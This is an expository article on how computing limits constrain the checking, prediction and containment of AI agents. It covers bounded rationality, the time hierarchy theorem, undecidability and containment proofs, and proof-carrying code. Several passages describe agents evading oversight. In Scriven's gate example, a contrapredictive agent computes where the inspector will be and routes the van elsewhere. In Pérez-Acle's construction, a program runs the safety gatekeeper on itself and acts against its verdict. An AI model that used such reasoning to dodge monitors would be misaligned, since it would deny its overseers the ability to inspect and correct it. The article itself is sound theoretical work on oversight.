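# Computationally bounded observers and the limits of predicting complex agents: what they imply for AI oversight

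## Bounded observers and the argument that they cannot check advanced AI

A bounded observer is a person or machine that has limited computing steps, memory and time in which to understand something. Every real observer is bounded. The limits start to matter when the observer is watching something that computes more than the observer can, such as a chess program, a route planner or an AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal). Such an agent may take more steps to reach a decision than any person could follow in the time available. Some people conclude from this that humans cannot check the decisions of advanced AI.

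Lawmakers have written rules that assume people can check advanced AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) discuss in *Regulating AI Agents*, requires that high-risk AI systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. After a delay, the high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An overseer is the person or system whose task is to approve, correct or stop an agent's decisions. If no overseer can check what an advanced agent decides, then either effective oversight must mean something other than checking, or the requirement cannot be met.

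### Bounded rationality

The study of limited reasoners goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s commonly modelled people as knowing every option, ranking every outcome and calculating the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

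Simon's alternative was a cruder scale of value, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. Someone selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price can take the first offer that reaches it, without comparing every offer that might arrive. Simon tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen further moves, eight for each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100.

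According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced that term in 1957. His dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) names two limits, on knowledge and on computational capacity. The two are easily confused, but only the limit on capacity is at issue here. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that separates them, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes every digit, so the person lacks only the computation, which may well cost more than the bet is worth. Standard theories of rational choice exclude this predicament because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

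An overseer of an AI agent can be in Savage's position too. Even with the agent's full program and all its inputs, the overseer might not have time to work out what the agent will do.

### The observer's budget

An observer's budget consists of its speed of *r* steps a second, the *D* seconds it has before a deadline, and the *M* items it can keep in memory. It can take at most *r* × *D* steps and use at most *M* intermediate results at a time. For example, a clerk at a delivery depot who does one addition or comparison a second and has ten minutes before the van leaves can take at most 600 steps.

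A bounded observer can run out of memory before running out of time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that a person approving an agent's actions must keep in mind, at each decision, the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. They argue that current interfaces do not support people in doing this.

The *cognitive horizon* of an observer is the largest amount of reasoning that the observer can carry out or survey in the time available. This is a working term, not a standard measure, and a person's horizon has no single value because it depends on the deadline, tools and experience. A notebook adds memory, for example, and a calculator adds speed. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon described people as serial thinkers whose elementary operations are much slower than a computer's. He also reported that chess experts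 store a large collection of familiar patterns, together with ways of exploiting them, and seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. Two people who think equally fast can therefore have quite different horizons when they look at the same chess position.

Machines are also bounded observers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "computationally bounded observer" to learning systems. What such an observer can find in data depends on its computing resources as well as on the data.

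### One delivery route, four tasks

A van has to leave its depot, visit 19 other stops and return. An agent plans the route, and a clerk oversees it. There are 19 choices for the first stop, then 18, then 17, and so on, but this counts every loop twice because the van can drive it in either direction. That leaves 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16. Checking them all would take almost two billion years for a clerk who looked at one a second, and almost two years for a computer that tried a billion a second.

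In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster way to plan routes. For each group of stops, and each stop outside it, the method finds the shortest path that leaves the depot, passes through the whole group and ends at the outside stop. It starts with small groups and reuses their answers for larger ones. For 20 stops, this takes about 45 million additions and about 40 million comparisons, and requires storing about five million distances. A modern computer can do this easily, but the clerk, at one addition or comparison a second, would need about 32 months of nonstop work.

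There are four different things the clerk might try to do about the agent's route, and their costs are nowhere near each other.

*Predicting* means stating the route before the agent produces it. How long this takes depends on what the clerk knows about the agent. If the agent always drives to the nearest stop it has not yet visited, the clerk can work out the route by looking at 190 distances, which takes about three minutes. If the clerk knows only that the agent always returns the shortest route, the clerk has to find the shortest route to predict it, which takes the same 32 months by the 1962 method. A clerk who has watched the agent choose the same route for the same stops every Monday will probably predict next Monday's route correctly without calculating anything.

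*Following* a decision means going through the steps that led to it and seeing that each is sound. To do this, the clerk needs a trace, a record of the agent's reasoning steps. Each line of the trace here is an addition or a comparison that a child could verify, but there are millions of lines. Following is different from predicting, and the Monday clerk predicts without following. If the agent picked its route by drawing lots, the clerk could follow that procedure completely without being able to predict the route.

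*Checking* means establishing that a stated claim about the decision is true, by whatever means, so its cost depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is that the route is under 120 kilometres long. The clerk makes sure that every stop appears once, adds up 20 distances and compares the total with 120. This takes less than a minute, and how the agent found the route makes no difference to it. (The clerk does need a correct table of distances, and a specification, which is an exact statement of what an acceptable route must satisfy. Here "under 120 kilometres" serves as one. Many of the decisions that people would like to hand to agents come with nothing so neat.)

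A claim that no shorter route exists is harder to check. If it is false, a single shorter route refutes it, and adding up that route's length also takes 20 additions. If it is true, the clerk has to rule out every other route, and knowing the length of this one doesn't help. Computers can now solve large versions of this problem, which mathematicians call the travelling-salesman problem, although Simon used it to argue that the best solution is out of reach for both people and computers once the problem has any size. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports a shortest tour of 383 mountain peaks that a desktop computer found in 0.88 seconds. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a far larger tour, with a proof that none is shorter, even though the number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. The number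 of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a good method needs. Checking that a tour is the shortest is still harder than checking its length. A patient person could add up the 81,998 walking times in about a day, but the total would not show that the tour is the shortest.

The remaining task is to *limit* the effects of the decision. The depot can give the van only enough fuel for 150 kilometres, or keep the gate to the motorway locked. It can do either without knowing anything about the route.

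### The argument in six steps

People usually state the case against human checking as a single claim, that nobody can check a mind that thinks more than they do, but the argument has six steps.

(1) An overseer has a fixed budget of computing steps, memory and time.

(2) An advanced agent's decision can rest on more computation than that budget covers.

(3) No shortcut gives the overseer the decision or its grounds.

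(4) So the overseer can neither predict the decision nor follow the reasoning behind it.

(5) Checking a decision requires predicting it or following it.

(6) So the overseer cannot check the decision.

Steps (1), (2), (3) and (5) are premises. Step (4) follows from (1), (2) and (3), and step (6) follows from (4) and (5), so anyone who rejects (6) has to reject a premise.

The scope of the conclusion depends on the word "can" in (2). If some of an advanced agent's decisions rest on more computation than the overseer has, then (6) holds only for those decisions. The broader claim that humans cannot check advanced AI at all would require showing that all its decisions, or at least all the ones that matter, are of this kind. The argument also does not address limiting an agent's actions, which an overseer can do without being able to check its decisions.

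*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to (6) by a different argument. It defines a verifier that judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs and within a time limit. Since there are infinitely many possible inputs, such a verifier sees only a fragment of what the system would do. The obstacle is the number of situations rather than the depth of reasoning in any one of them, so it would arise even for an agent that computed very little. The argument also concerns whether a system as a whole is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as intended across all situations, while the six steps concern a single decision.

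### What would count against each premise

Under premise (1), an overseer's budget is not only finite, which nobody disputes, but also fixed while the agent's computation grows. An arrangement in which the two grow together would be evidence against the premise. This might involve more reviewers, an agent that has to wait for approval, or other AI systems that do part of the overseer's work. Gardhouse and colleagues note that waiting makes agents less useful, because much of their value comes from running without people. The budget could also shrink. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems reduces the attention and skill that oversight needs.

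Premise (2) is an empirical claim. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents now produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. This is only indirect support, because the volume of output does not show how much computation a decision depends on. An agent may write ten thousand lines of log before a decision that depends on only one of them. To count against (2), a study would have to show that the decisions with serious consequences rest on little computation, or that most of the computation behind them does not affect the result.

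A shortcut would be evidence against (3), and the history of computing has many. The 1962 method replaced 6 × 10^16 routes with about 85 million additions and comparisons, and Simon replaced 10^24 chess continuations with fewer than 100. But Simon's search found a satisfactory move, whereas predicting an opponent requires finding the exact move the opponent will play. A shortcut to the decision also need not supply its grounds, as the Monday clerk shows, so (3) makes two claims that need separate tests. Supporting (3) would require a mathematical proof that no faster method exists, because failing to find a shortcut proves little.

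Premise (5) is the step from predicting and following to checking. Even one procedure that lets an overseer establish that a claim is true, without predicting the decision or following the reasoning, would count against it. The clerk's 20 additions are such a procedure for a claim about length, and in general checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. A defender of (5) can reply that overseers care about other claims, such as that a decision is the best one available or that it will do no harm, and that no procedure can check these with little computation. The relevant evidence therefore concerns those claims: theorems on what a weak checker can verify, and experiments in which people or weaker models evaluate the work of stronger systems.

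Researchers on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, assume that (5) is false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) require an oversight mechanism to stay reliable even when a "bounded overseer" cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a weaker requirement. It requires that reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens, but not that they understand every internal computation.

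## What complexity theory proves about predicting a process that computes more

Premise (3) of the argument is that no shortcut gives the overseer an agent's decision or its grounds. Proving this would require ruling out every faster method, including undiscovered ones. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has few results that strong. For example, nobody has proved that a fast method for finding the shortest route through a list of cities is impossible. But the time hierarchy theorem does rule out every sufficiently faster method for some problems, and it is the best formal support for premise (3). *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) proved its first version.

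### The time hierarchy theorem

Computer scientists describe a method's running time by how its number of steps grows with the length *n* of the input. A method that takes 1,000 × n^2 steps is slower than one that takes n^3 steps on inputs shorter than 1,000, but faster on all longer inputs, and the gap widens as n grows. n^2 is of lower order than n^3, meaning that the ratio of n^2 to n^3 shrinks towards zero as n grows.

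The theorem is about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For any suitable function f, some yes-or-no problem can be solved by a machine in time proportional to f(n), but not by any machine in time of lower order than f(n)/log f(n). A function is suitable if a machine can compute f(n) within about f(n) steps, which is true of n^2, n^3, 2^n and the other functions that usually come up. So some problems can be solved in about n^3 steps, but no method solves them in about n^2.

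The proof constructs such a problem. A program is a piece of text, so one machine can take another machine's program as its input. Let D be a machine whose input is the program of some machine M, followed by any number of zeros. D works as follows.

1. It calculates f(n)/log f(n) for an input of this length and sets a counter to that number.
2. It simulates M, step by step, on the same input that D itself received, until M finishes or the counter runs out.
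3. If M finishes with "yes", D outputs "no". If M finishes with "no", D outputs "yes". If the counter runs out first, D outputs "no".

Updating the counter and managing the simulation multiply the work by about log f(n), so D's total running time is proportional to f(n).

Suppose a predictor P always gives D's output and runs in time of lower order than f(n)/log f(n). We give P and D the same input, which is P's own program followed by zeros. D's simulation of P is slower than P by a constant factor, but P's lower-order running time makes up for that on long inputs. With enough zeros, the simulation therefore finishes before the counter runs out. D then outputs the opposite of what P outputs, so P is wrong about D on this input. The same argument applies to every predictor that runs this fast.

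A table with invented outputs for three predictors shows why mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The row for D reverses the entries on the diagonal, so it differs from each predictor's row in at least one place.

| | Input made from P1 | Input made from P2 | Input made from P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **yes** | no | no |
| P2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| P3 | no | yes | **no** |
| D | no | no | yes |

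The logarithm comes from the extra steps a Turing machine needs to keep a counter on its tape. In models closer to a real computer, where a program can reach any memory cell directly, a constant factor replaces it.

### From predictors to gatekeepers

D is a mathematical device with no goals, but a similar construction works against an overseer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and must decide whether the program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. The gatekeeper can always find out by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is right about every program can be much faster than that in the worst case. For any gatekeeper, there is a short program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, performs the forbidden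 operation if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. If the gatekeeper reaches its verdict early enough for the program to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong.

Pérez-Acle also built these programs and ran them against eight gatekeepers, whose limits ranged from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full T steps was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated it for half as long.

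### What the theorem leaves open

A predictor that fails on D may fail only on inputs built to defeat it. Whether ordinary programs resemble those inputs is an empirical question. Pérez-Acle offers some evidence from 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the 24-instruction programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. These results show that a worst-case theorem can hold even when the worst case is rare, though the percentages probably don't carry over to AI agents, which are neither tiny nor random.

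The theorem also doesn't limit how quickly any single decision can be predicted. For one fixed input, a very fast program can always give the right answer by just printing it, though the difficulty is knowing which program that is. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every input, so it doesn't apply to the clerk who remembers last Monday's route.

The result also does not apply to a particular agent until someone proves that the agent's problem is as hard as D's. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this in 1981 for chess generalised to boards of any size. They proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. But their proof places no limit on a program that plays on the ordinary board, because that board has a fixed number of squares.

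For most problems that people would give an agent, the known limits depend on the conjecture that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that some method solves in at most a fixed power of n steps, where n is the length of the input. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer has evidence that a method can check that quickly. If the conjecture is true, no method can always find the shortest route through a list of cities that quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture as open and perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. There is already a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption of the same kind. The time hierarchy theorem needs no such assumption, but it covers mostly artificial problems.

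The result also concerns only the output. Premise (3) further claims that no shortcut gives the overseer the *grounds* of a decision, and a proof that outputs are hard to predict neither supports nor weakens that claim.

### Why more observers may not help

An overseer who is short of time can speed up some work greatly by hiring help. The 1962 method for planning routes deals with small groups of stops before larger ones, but the calculations for groups of the same size do not depend on each other. If passing the sheets around took no time, a thousand clerks could share these calculations and finish in about a day instead of 32 months.

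Other work is harder to share. In a circuit of a million logic gates, each gate outputs "yes" or "no" depending on the outputs of earlier gates, so a clerk can't evaluate a gate until the gates that feed it have been evaluated. If the circuit is deep, most of the thousand clerks spend most of their time waiting, and nobody knows a general way to avoid the waiting.

Evaluating such circuits is *P-complete*, meaning that the problem is in P and that many processors working in parallel can efficiently translate every other problem in P into it. If a large number of processors could evaluate any circuit almost at once, they could therefore solve every problem in P almost at once. Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible and that some computations are inherently sequential. Nobody has proved it, so this limit is less certain than the hierarchy theorem. It also allows modest gains,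 so a thousand processors might still finish fifty times sooner than one.

Work can sometimes be split among many people even when each step depends on the one before. Suppose every gate in the circuit depends on just one earlier gate, so that the million gates form a chain. Each clerk can take a stretch of a thousand gates and work out its output for both possible inputs, without waiting for the earlier stretches. Someone then joins the thousand results together. A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. That is a reason to suspect that extra reviewers could not predict its conclusion much sooner, but it doesn't prove it.

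Once the agent has produced a trace, the work is easier to divide. Each line already contains the intermediate results it relies on, so a thousand clerks can each verify 85,000 lines without waiting for one another.

### Undecidability

D always finishes because it has a counter. A similar construction without the counter gives a limit that no amount of time removes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a procedure H could do this, we could write a program G that takes another program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. G loops forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong.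 A problem that no always-finishing procedure solves for every input is called *undecidable*.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. This covers "never reveals a password" but not "is shorter than 100 lines", which depends on how the code is written.

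In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied these results to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) decides whether a program R, given input D, will harm humans. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation, which by itself harms no one, and then performs a harmful action. This program harms humans if and only if the computation halts. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

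To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. Under these assumptions, no procedure gives the right verdict on every input, even for this single machine.

The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the title. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A strategy that stops the machine whenever there is any doubt would protect people but fail this definition. They prove that no strategy can sort every case correctly. They accept that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but not zero.

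Pérez-Acle explains that observation can confirm every violation, because anyone who keeps watching a program will eventually see any forbidden operation it performs. No corresponding evidence can confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that has behaved safely so far might perform the operation at its next step. In his example, a program searches through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

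Using another AI system to do the checking does not remove the limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends an impossibility result about halting to AI systems that check programs for other properties, including harmful behaviour. The result holds even when the checking system is itself well behaved.

### Real machines are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, note that it does not strictly apply to a real machine, whose memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so if it runs undisturbed for more than 2^n steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself from then on. Anyone who runs it that long therefore knows whether it will ever do something forbidden.

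Kang and Kim add that nobody can carry out this check. Three hundred bits, less than it takes to store forty characters of text, already allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle applies the diagonal argument again to show that no cleverer method makes the check feasible in general. A checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and roughly as much memory as the programs it judges.

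*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats finiteness as a design principle for AI systems. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops. If its inputs are L bits long and there is an exact test for acceptable outputs, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and test every output. This check may never finish when engineers put the network in a loop, as they do to build an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the loop to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Whether every output is acceptable then becomes decidable again, though, as they say, not necessarily tractable.

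*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that a self-modifying system may become any of infinitely many finite systems, and that no procedure can certify a property for all of them. This matters for a system that keeps acquiring hardware. But on a machine with a fixed n bits of memory, a program that rewrites itself only moves the machine from one of its 2^n states to another, so the exhaustive check also covers the rewritten versions, though the time it takes is still a problem.

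### Particular programs and programs with proofs

In 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for *arbitrary* programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Engineers have also verified that an operating system meets its specification. CSER disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, arguing that its designers could build it not to.

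One of the examples in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* now supports CSER's side. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks which halting machine of a given size writes the most symbols. They reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. People were able to settle all the cases of one size even though the general problem is still undecidable.

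CSER shows that proofs about a particular AI system are not ruled out. Whether anyone can find such a proof for a large trained network is a separate question, and CSER accepts that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

A designer can also refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof of its own safety, an approach called proof-carrying code. This leaves only the proof to check, with no need to decide whether programs without one are safe. Hasan (2026) proves in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that any fixed verifier that never approves an unsafe system must fail to certify some safe ones once they are complex enough, and therefore recommends requiring a proof with each system.

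This policy rejects some safe programs, and how many depends on the rules and the programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that never approve an unsafe program could certify 98.2% of them as free of the forbidden operation. When the requirement was that a program's published output not depend on a secret, the same kind of method certified 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish.

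Proof-carrying code also needs an exact statement of what must be proved. In Pérez-Acle's model, the forbidden operation is a single named instruction, as is harm in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. An agent that sends emails and moves money has no "harm" instruction, so a proof about named instructions may leave out most of what worries an overseer.

### Cost is the limit that binds an overseer

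Undecidability limits what an overseer could predict even with unlimited time. A real overseer has limited time, so some decidable questions are also out of reach. The clerk with ten minutes cannot work out the shortest route, even though the problem is decidable and a computer solves it easily. Most oversight questions also have deadlines. Whether an agent will delete a database within the next hour is decidable, because running the agent for an hour in an exact copy of its environment answers the question. But that takes an hour, and the copy may be expensive or impossible to make.

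Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) separate these two kinds of limit in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that sorts the known results into five groups. They place the halting problem, Rice's theorem and the containment result under deduction, and limits on memory and computing power under intractability. The other groups cover learning from finite data, systems that observers cannot tell apart, and conflicting goals. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also warn that some theorems in the literature have hidden assumptions, and note that the proof that AI is uncontrollable holds only "under degenerate conditions". The deductive results matter little to an overseer who would accept a very small risk of error, but that overseer still has to do the computation.

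Undecidability matters for guarantees with no time limit, such as one that an agent will never run a harmful program, whatever programs it writes in future. The practical remedy is to limit the guarantee to a fixed period or restrict which programs the agent may run.

Unlike undecidability, a lack of computing resources can sometimes be overcome. A better algorithm, a faster computer, a simpler agent or a proof supplied by the developer can each make a decision feasible for the overseer to check. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that this will not work for every process, so premise (3) cannot be rejected on the ground that a shortcut always exists. But the argument against human checking also requires that the decisions of advanced agents be among those without shortcuts, and showing that takes evidence about those agents and the problems they solve.

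## Predicting an agent that can anticipate the prediction

The program D in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem defeats predictors because mathematicians designed it to. A person who dislikes being predictable can try to do the same by working out the prediction and then doing something else. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that nobody can predict such a person, even in principle. If he was right, there are agents that no amount of computation would let an overseer predict.

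### Scriven's argument

Suppose an agent must send a van out of a depot through either the north gate or the south gate. The north gate is five minutes quicker. An overseer has one inspector, whose inspection takes twenty minutes, and wants to post the inspector at the gate the van will use.

If the agent expects the inspector at the north gate, it saves fifteen minutes by using the south gate. Scriven calls such an agent *contrapredictive*, meaning it gains more by escaping prediction than it loses by taking its worst option instead of its best. Without that motive, the agent is easy to predict. If the inspection took only three minutes, the agent would use the north gate whether or not the inspector was there.

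The argument also assumes that the agent knows what information the overseer is using and has time to work out everything this information implies about its own choice. Suppose the information correctly implies that the van will go north. The agent works out the same thing, expects the inspector at the north gate and sends the van south, which contradicts the supposition that it will go north. The same happens if the information implies "south". Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none.

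The overseer gains nothing by keeping the prediction secret or reversing it at the last moment, because the agent calculates the prediction itself and duplicates any reversal. Scriven argues that when there are many options, knowing that the agent always does the opposite of what the overseer expects does little to make it predictable. If the depot had fifty gates, this knowledge would rule out only one.

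Nothing in the argument requires the agent to be human. Scriven writes that contrapredictive motivation is "a simple matter to program" into a computer.

### The Compatibility Premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven's argument depends on an unstated premise. Scriven has to assume that the overseer can calculate enough to reach a prediction, because otherwise its failure shows only that this particular overseer is too slow. He also has to assume that the agent can calculate enough to duplicate the prediction. But the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does. The unstated premise, which Lewis and Richardson call the *Compatibility Premise*, is that for some pair of calculation budgets, both sides can finish calculating against each other.

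A small model shows how this premise can fail. Suppose the overseer predicts the agent by simulating it. This takes as many steps as the agent has, plus 10 to set up the simulation and read off the result. The agent simulates the overseer at the same extra cost. If the overseer has P steps and the agent has A steps, then:

- the overseer finishes only if P ≥ A + 10
- the agent finishes only if A ≥ P + 10

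Adding these together gives P + A ≥ P + A + 20, which is impossible. At most one side can finish.

| Overseer has | Overseer needs | Agent has | Agent needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 910 | 900 | 1,010 | The overseer predicts the gate |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,100 | 1,010 | The agent avoids the inspector |
| 1,000 | 1,015 | 1,005 | 1,010 | Neither finishes, so both guess |

If the agent has 900 steps, it runs out of time while still simulating the overseer and falls back on a default, such as the north gate. The overseer has enough steps to simulate the agent through to that default, and posts the inspector there. With 1,100 steps, the agent can simulate the overseer until the overseer runs out of time and uses its own default, so the agent sends the van to the other gate. With 1,005 steps, both sides use their defaults, and the inspector meets the van only if those defaults happen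 to be the same gate.

A cleverer prediction method would not let both the overseer and the agent finish. If the overseer found a shortcut and reached its prediction in 100 steps, an agent that knew the shortcut would need only 110 steps to duplicate the prediction.

Without the Compatibility Premise, two weaker claims still hold. For any agent, some possible overseer can do enough calculation to predict it. For any overseer, some possible agent can do enough calculation to avoid its predictions. These claims do not imply Scriven's conclusion that a single agent could be unpredictable to every possible overseer. Lewis and Richardson think the mistake is easy to make because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It can mean that each side could outdo any given opponent, or that both could finish their calculations when matched against each other. They compare this to an arms race,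 in which there may be no pair of arsenals that satisfies both countries. D has the same limitation as Scriven's agent, because a predictor with more time can run D and read its output.

Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by placing no limit on the agent's calculation. The agent would then delay its choice until it had either duplicated the prediction or found that the overseer could not finish, so no finite budget would be enough to predict it. But if the agent can be unlimited, so can the overseer. Then either both finish, which makes the premise true after all, or both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle. In any case, an agent that must dispatch a van this morning cannot delay its choice indefinitely.

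### Predictions that the agent can read

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object that the difficulty does not depend on how fast each side calculates. In their version, a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time, and a machine then reads the slip and produces the other number. The machine needs almost no computing power, yet no predictor, however fast, can write down the number the machine will produce. A correct prediction P would have to equal the machine's output A, but the machine makes A = not-P, so the predictor would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution.

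This setup has no randomness. If the predictor writes 0 on the slip whenever it cannot find a solution, the machine will then produce 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. The predictor still cannot correct its prediction by writing 1, because the machine would then produce 0.

An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because the machine could never read that observer's prediction. Rummens and Cuypers call this *external* predictability, and argue that determinism guarantees only this kind. A predictor inside the universe is *embedded*, so its prediction is a physical event that can affect the thing it predicts. The effect is often too small to matter. Calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, for example, but astronomers can ignore it.

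The reply to Scriven mostly holds despite this objection. Scriven's agent does not see the prediction and has to calculate it, so the two computing budgets still matter. Rummens and Cuypers accept that if both sides calculate at finite speeds, the result depends on the details of the two systems. To recover the paradox in that case, they stipulate that the predicted system is faster, which is the case in the second row of the table. In their own version, however, even a very simple agent can evade a powerful predictor if it can read the prediction. An overseer who leaves a prediction where the agent can read it therefore loses any advantage from having more computing power.

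Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a similar device, which has a red light and a green light and turns on the one that was not predicted. Dorst compares it to the contrary program in Turing's proof about the halting problem, and reports that Gijsbers argued in 2021 that this similarity is relevant to solving the paradox. The device receives its prediction from outside, whereas Turing's program contains the halting-tester and works out the answer for itself. Turing's program is therefore closer to Scriven's agent than the device is, although the program has no deadline.

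Philosophers disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we see that a perfect predictor and a working device cannot meet in this way. Dorst finds it mysterious that a device that will operate in the future could prevent someone from knowing the laws of nature now. Dorst answers that the laws only summarise everything that happens, including what the device does, so nobody could use the correct summary to make a prediction that the device falsifies. This dispute matters more to the philosophy of physics than to overseers, who never have complete knowledge of the laws and facts.

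### Rational players who learn from each other

In the cases so far, the predictor knows how the agent works, but an overseer might know only the agent's past actions. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that prediction from past actions alone can fail even when computing power is not a constraint.

Foster and Young's main example is matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. The overseer and the van play the same game with gates instead of coins. If the prize is always a dollar, each player does best by choosing heads half the time at random. Neither can predict the other's next coin, but each can predict the *probability* of heads, and they count that as a good prediction.

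They then change the prizes. If both coins are heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both are tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

A perfectly rational player will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player. Suppose B values chips at 3 and a coke at 2, and loses 1 by buying either prize for A. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability *p*, then:

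- heads is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p to B
- tails is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 to B

These are equal only if p is exactly 4/7. If B's estimate is slightly higher or lower, B plays one side for certain.

B's estimate comes from her initial beliefs and what has happened so far. After ten days there are only about a million possible histories, so she can have at most that many different estimates. But the value at which B is indifferent depends on her tastes, which could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that this value exactly equals one of those estimates is zero. The same is true of A, so on any given day both players almost certainly play one side without randomising.

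If both players were predicting well, each would be nearly sure what the other was about to do. But one of them is about to lose, and a rational player who expected to lose would choose differently. So at least one of them must be predicting badly. Foster and Young credit this version of the argument to the economist James Jordan. It assumes that players care only about the current round, while Foster and Young's own theorem also covers players who plan ahead.

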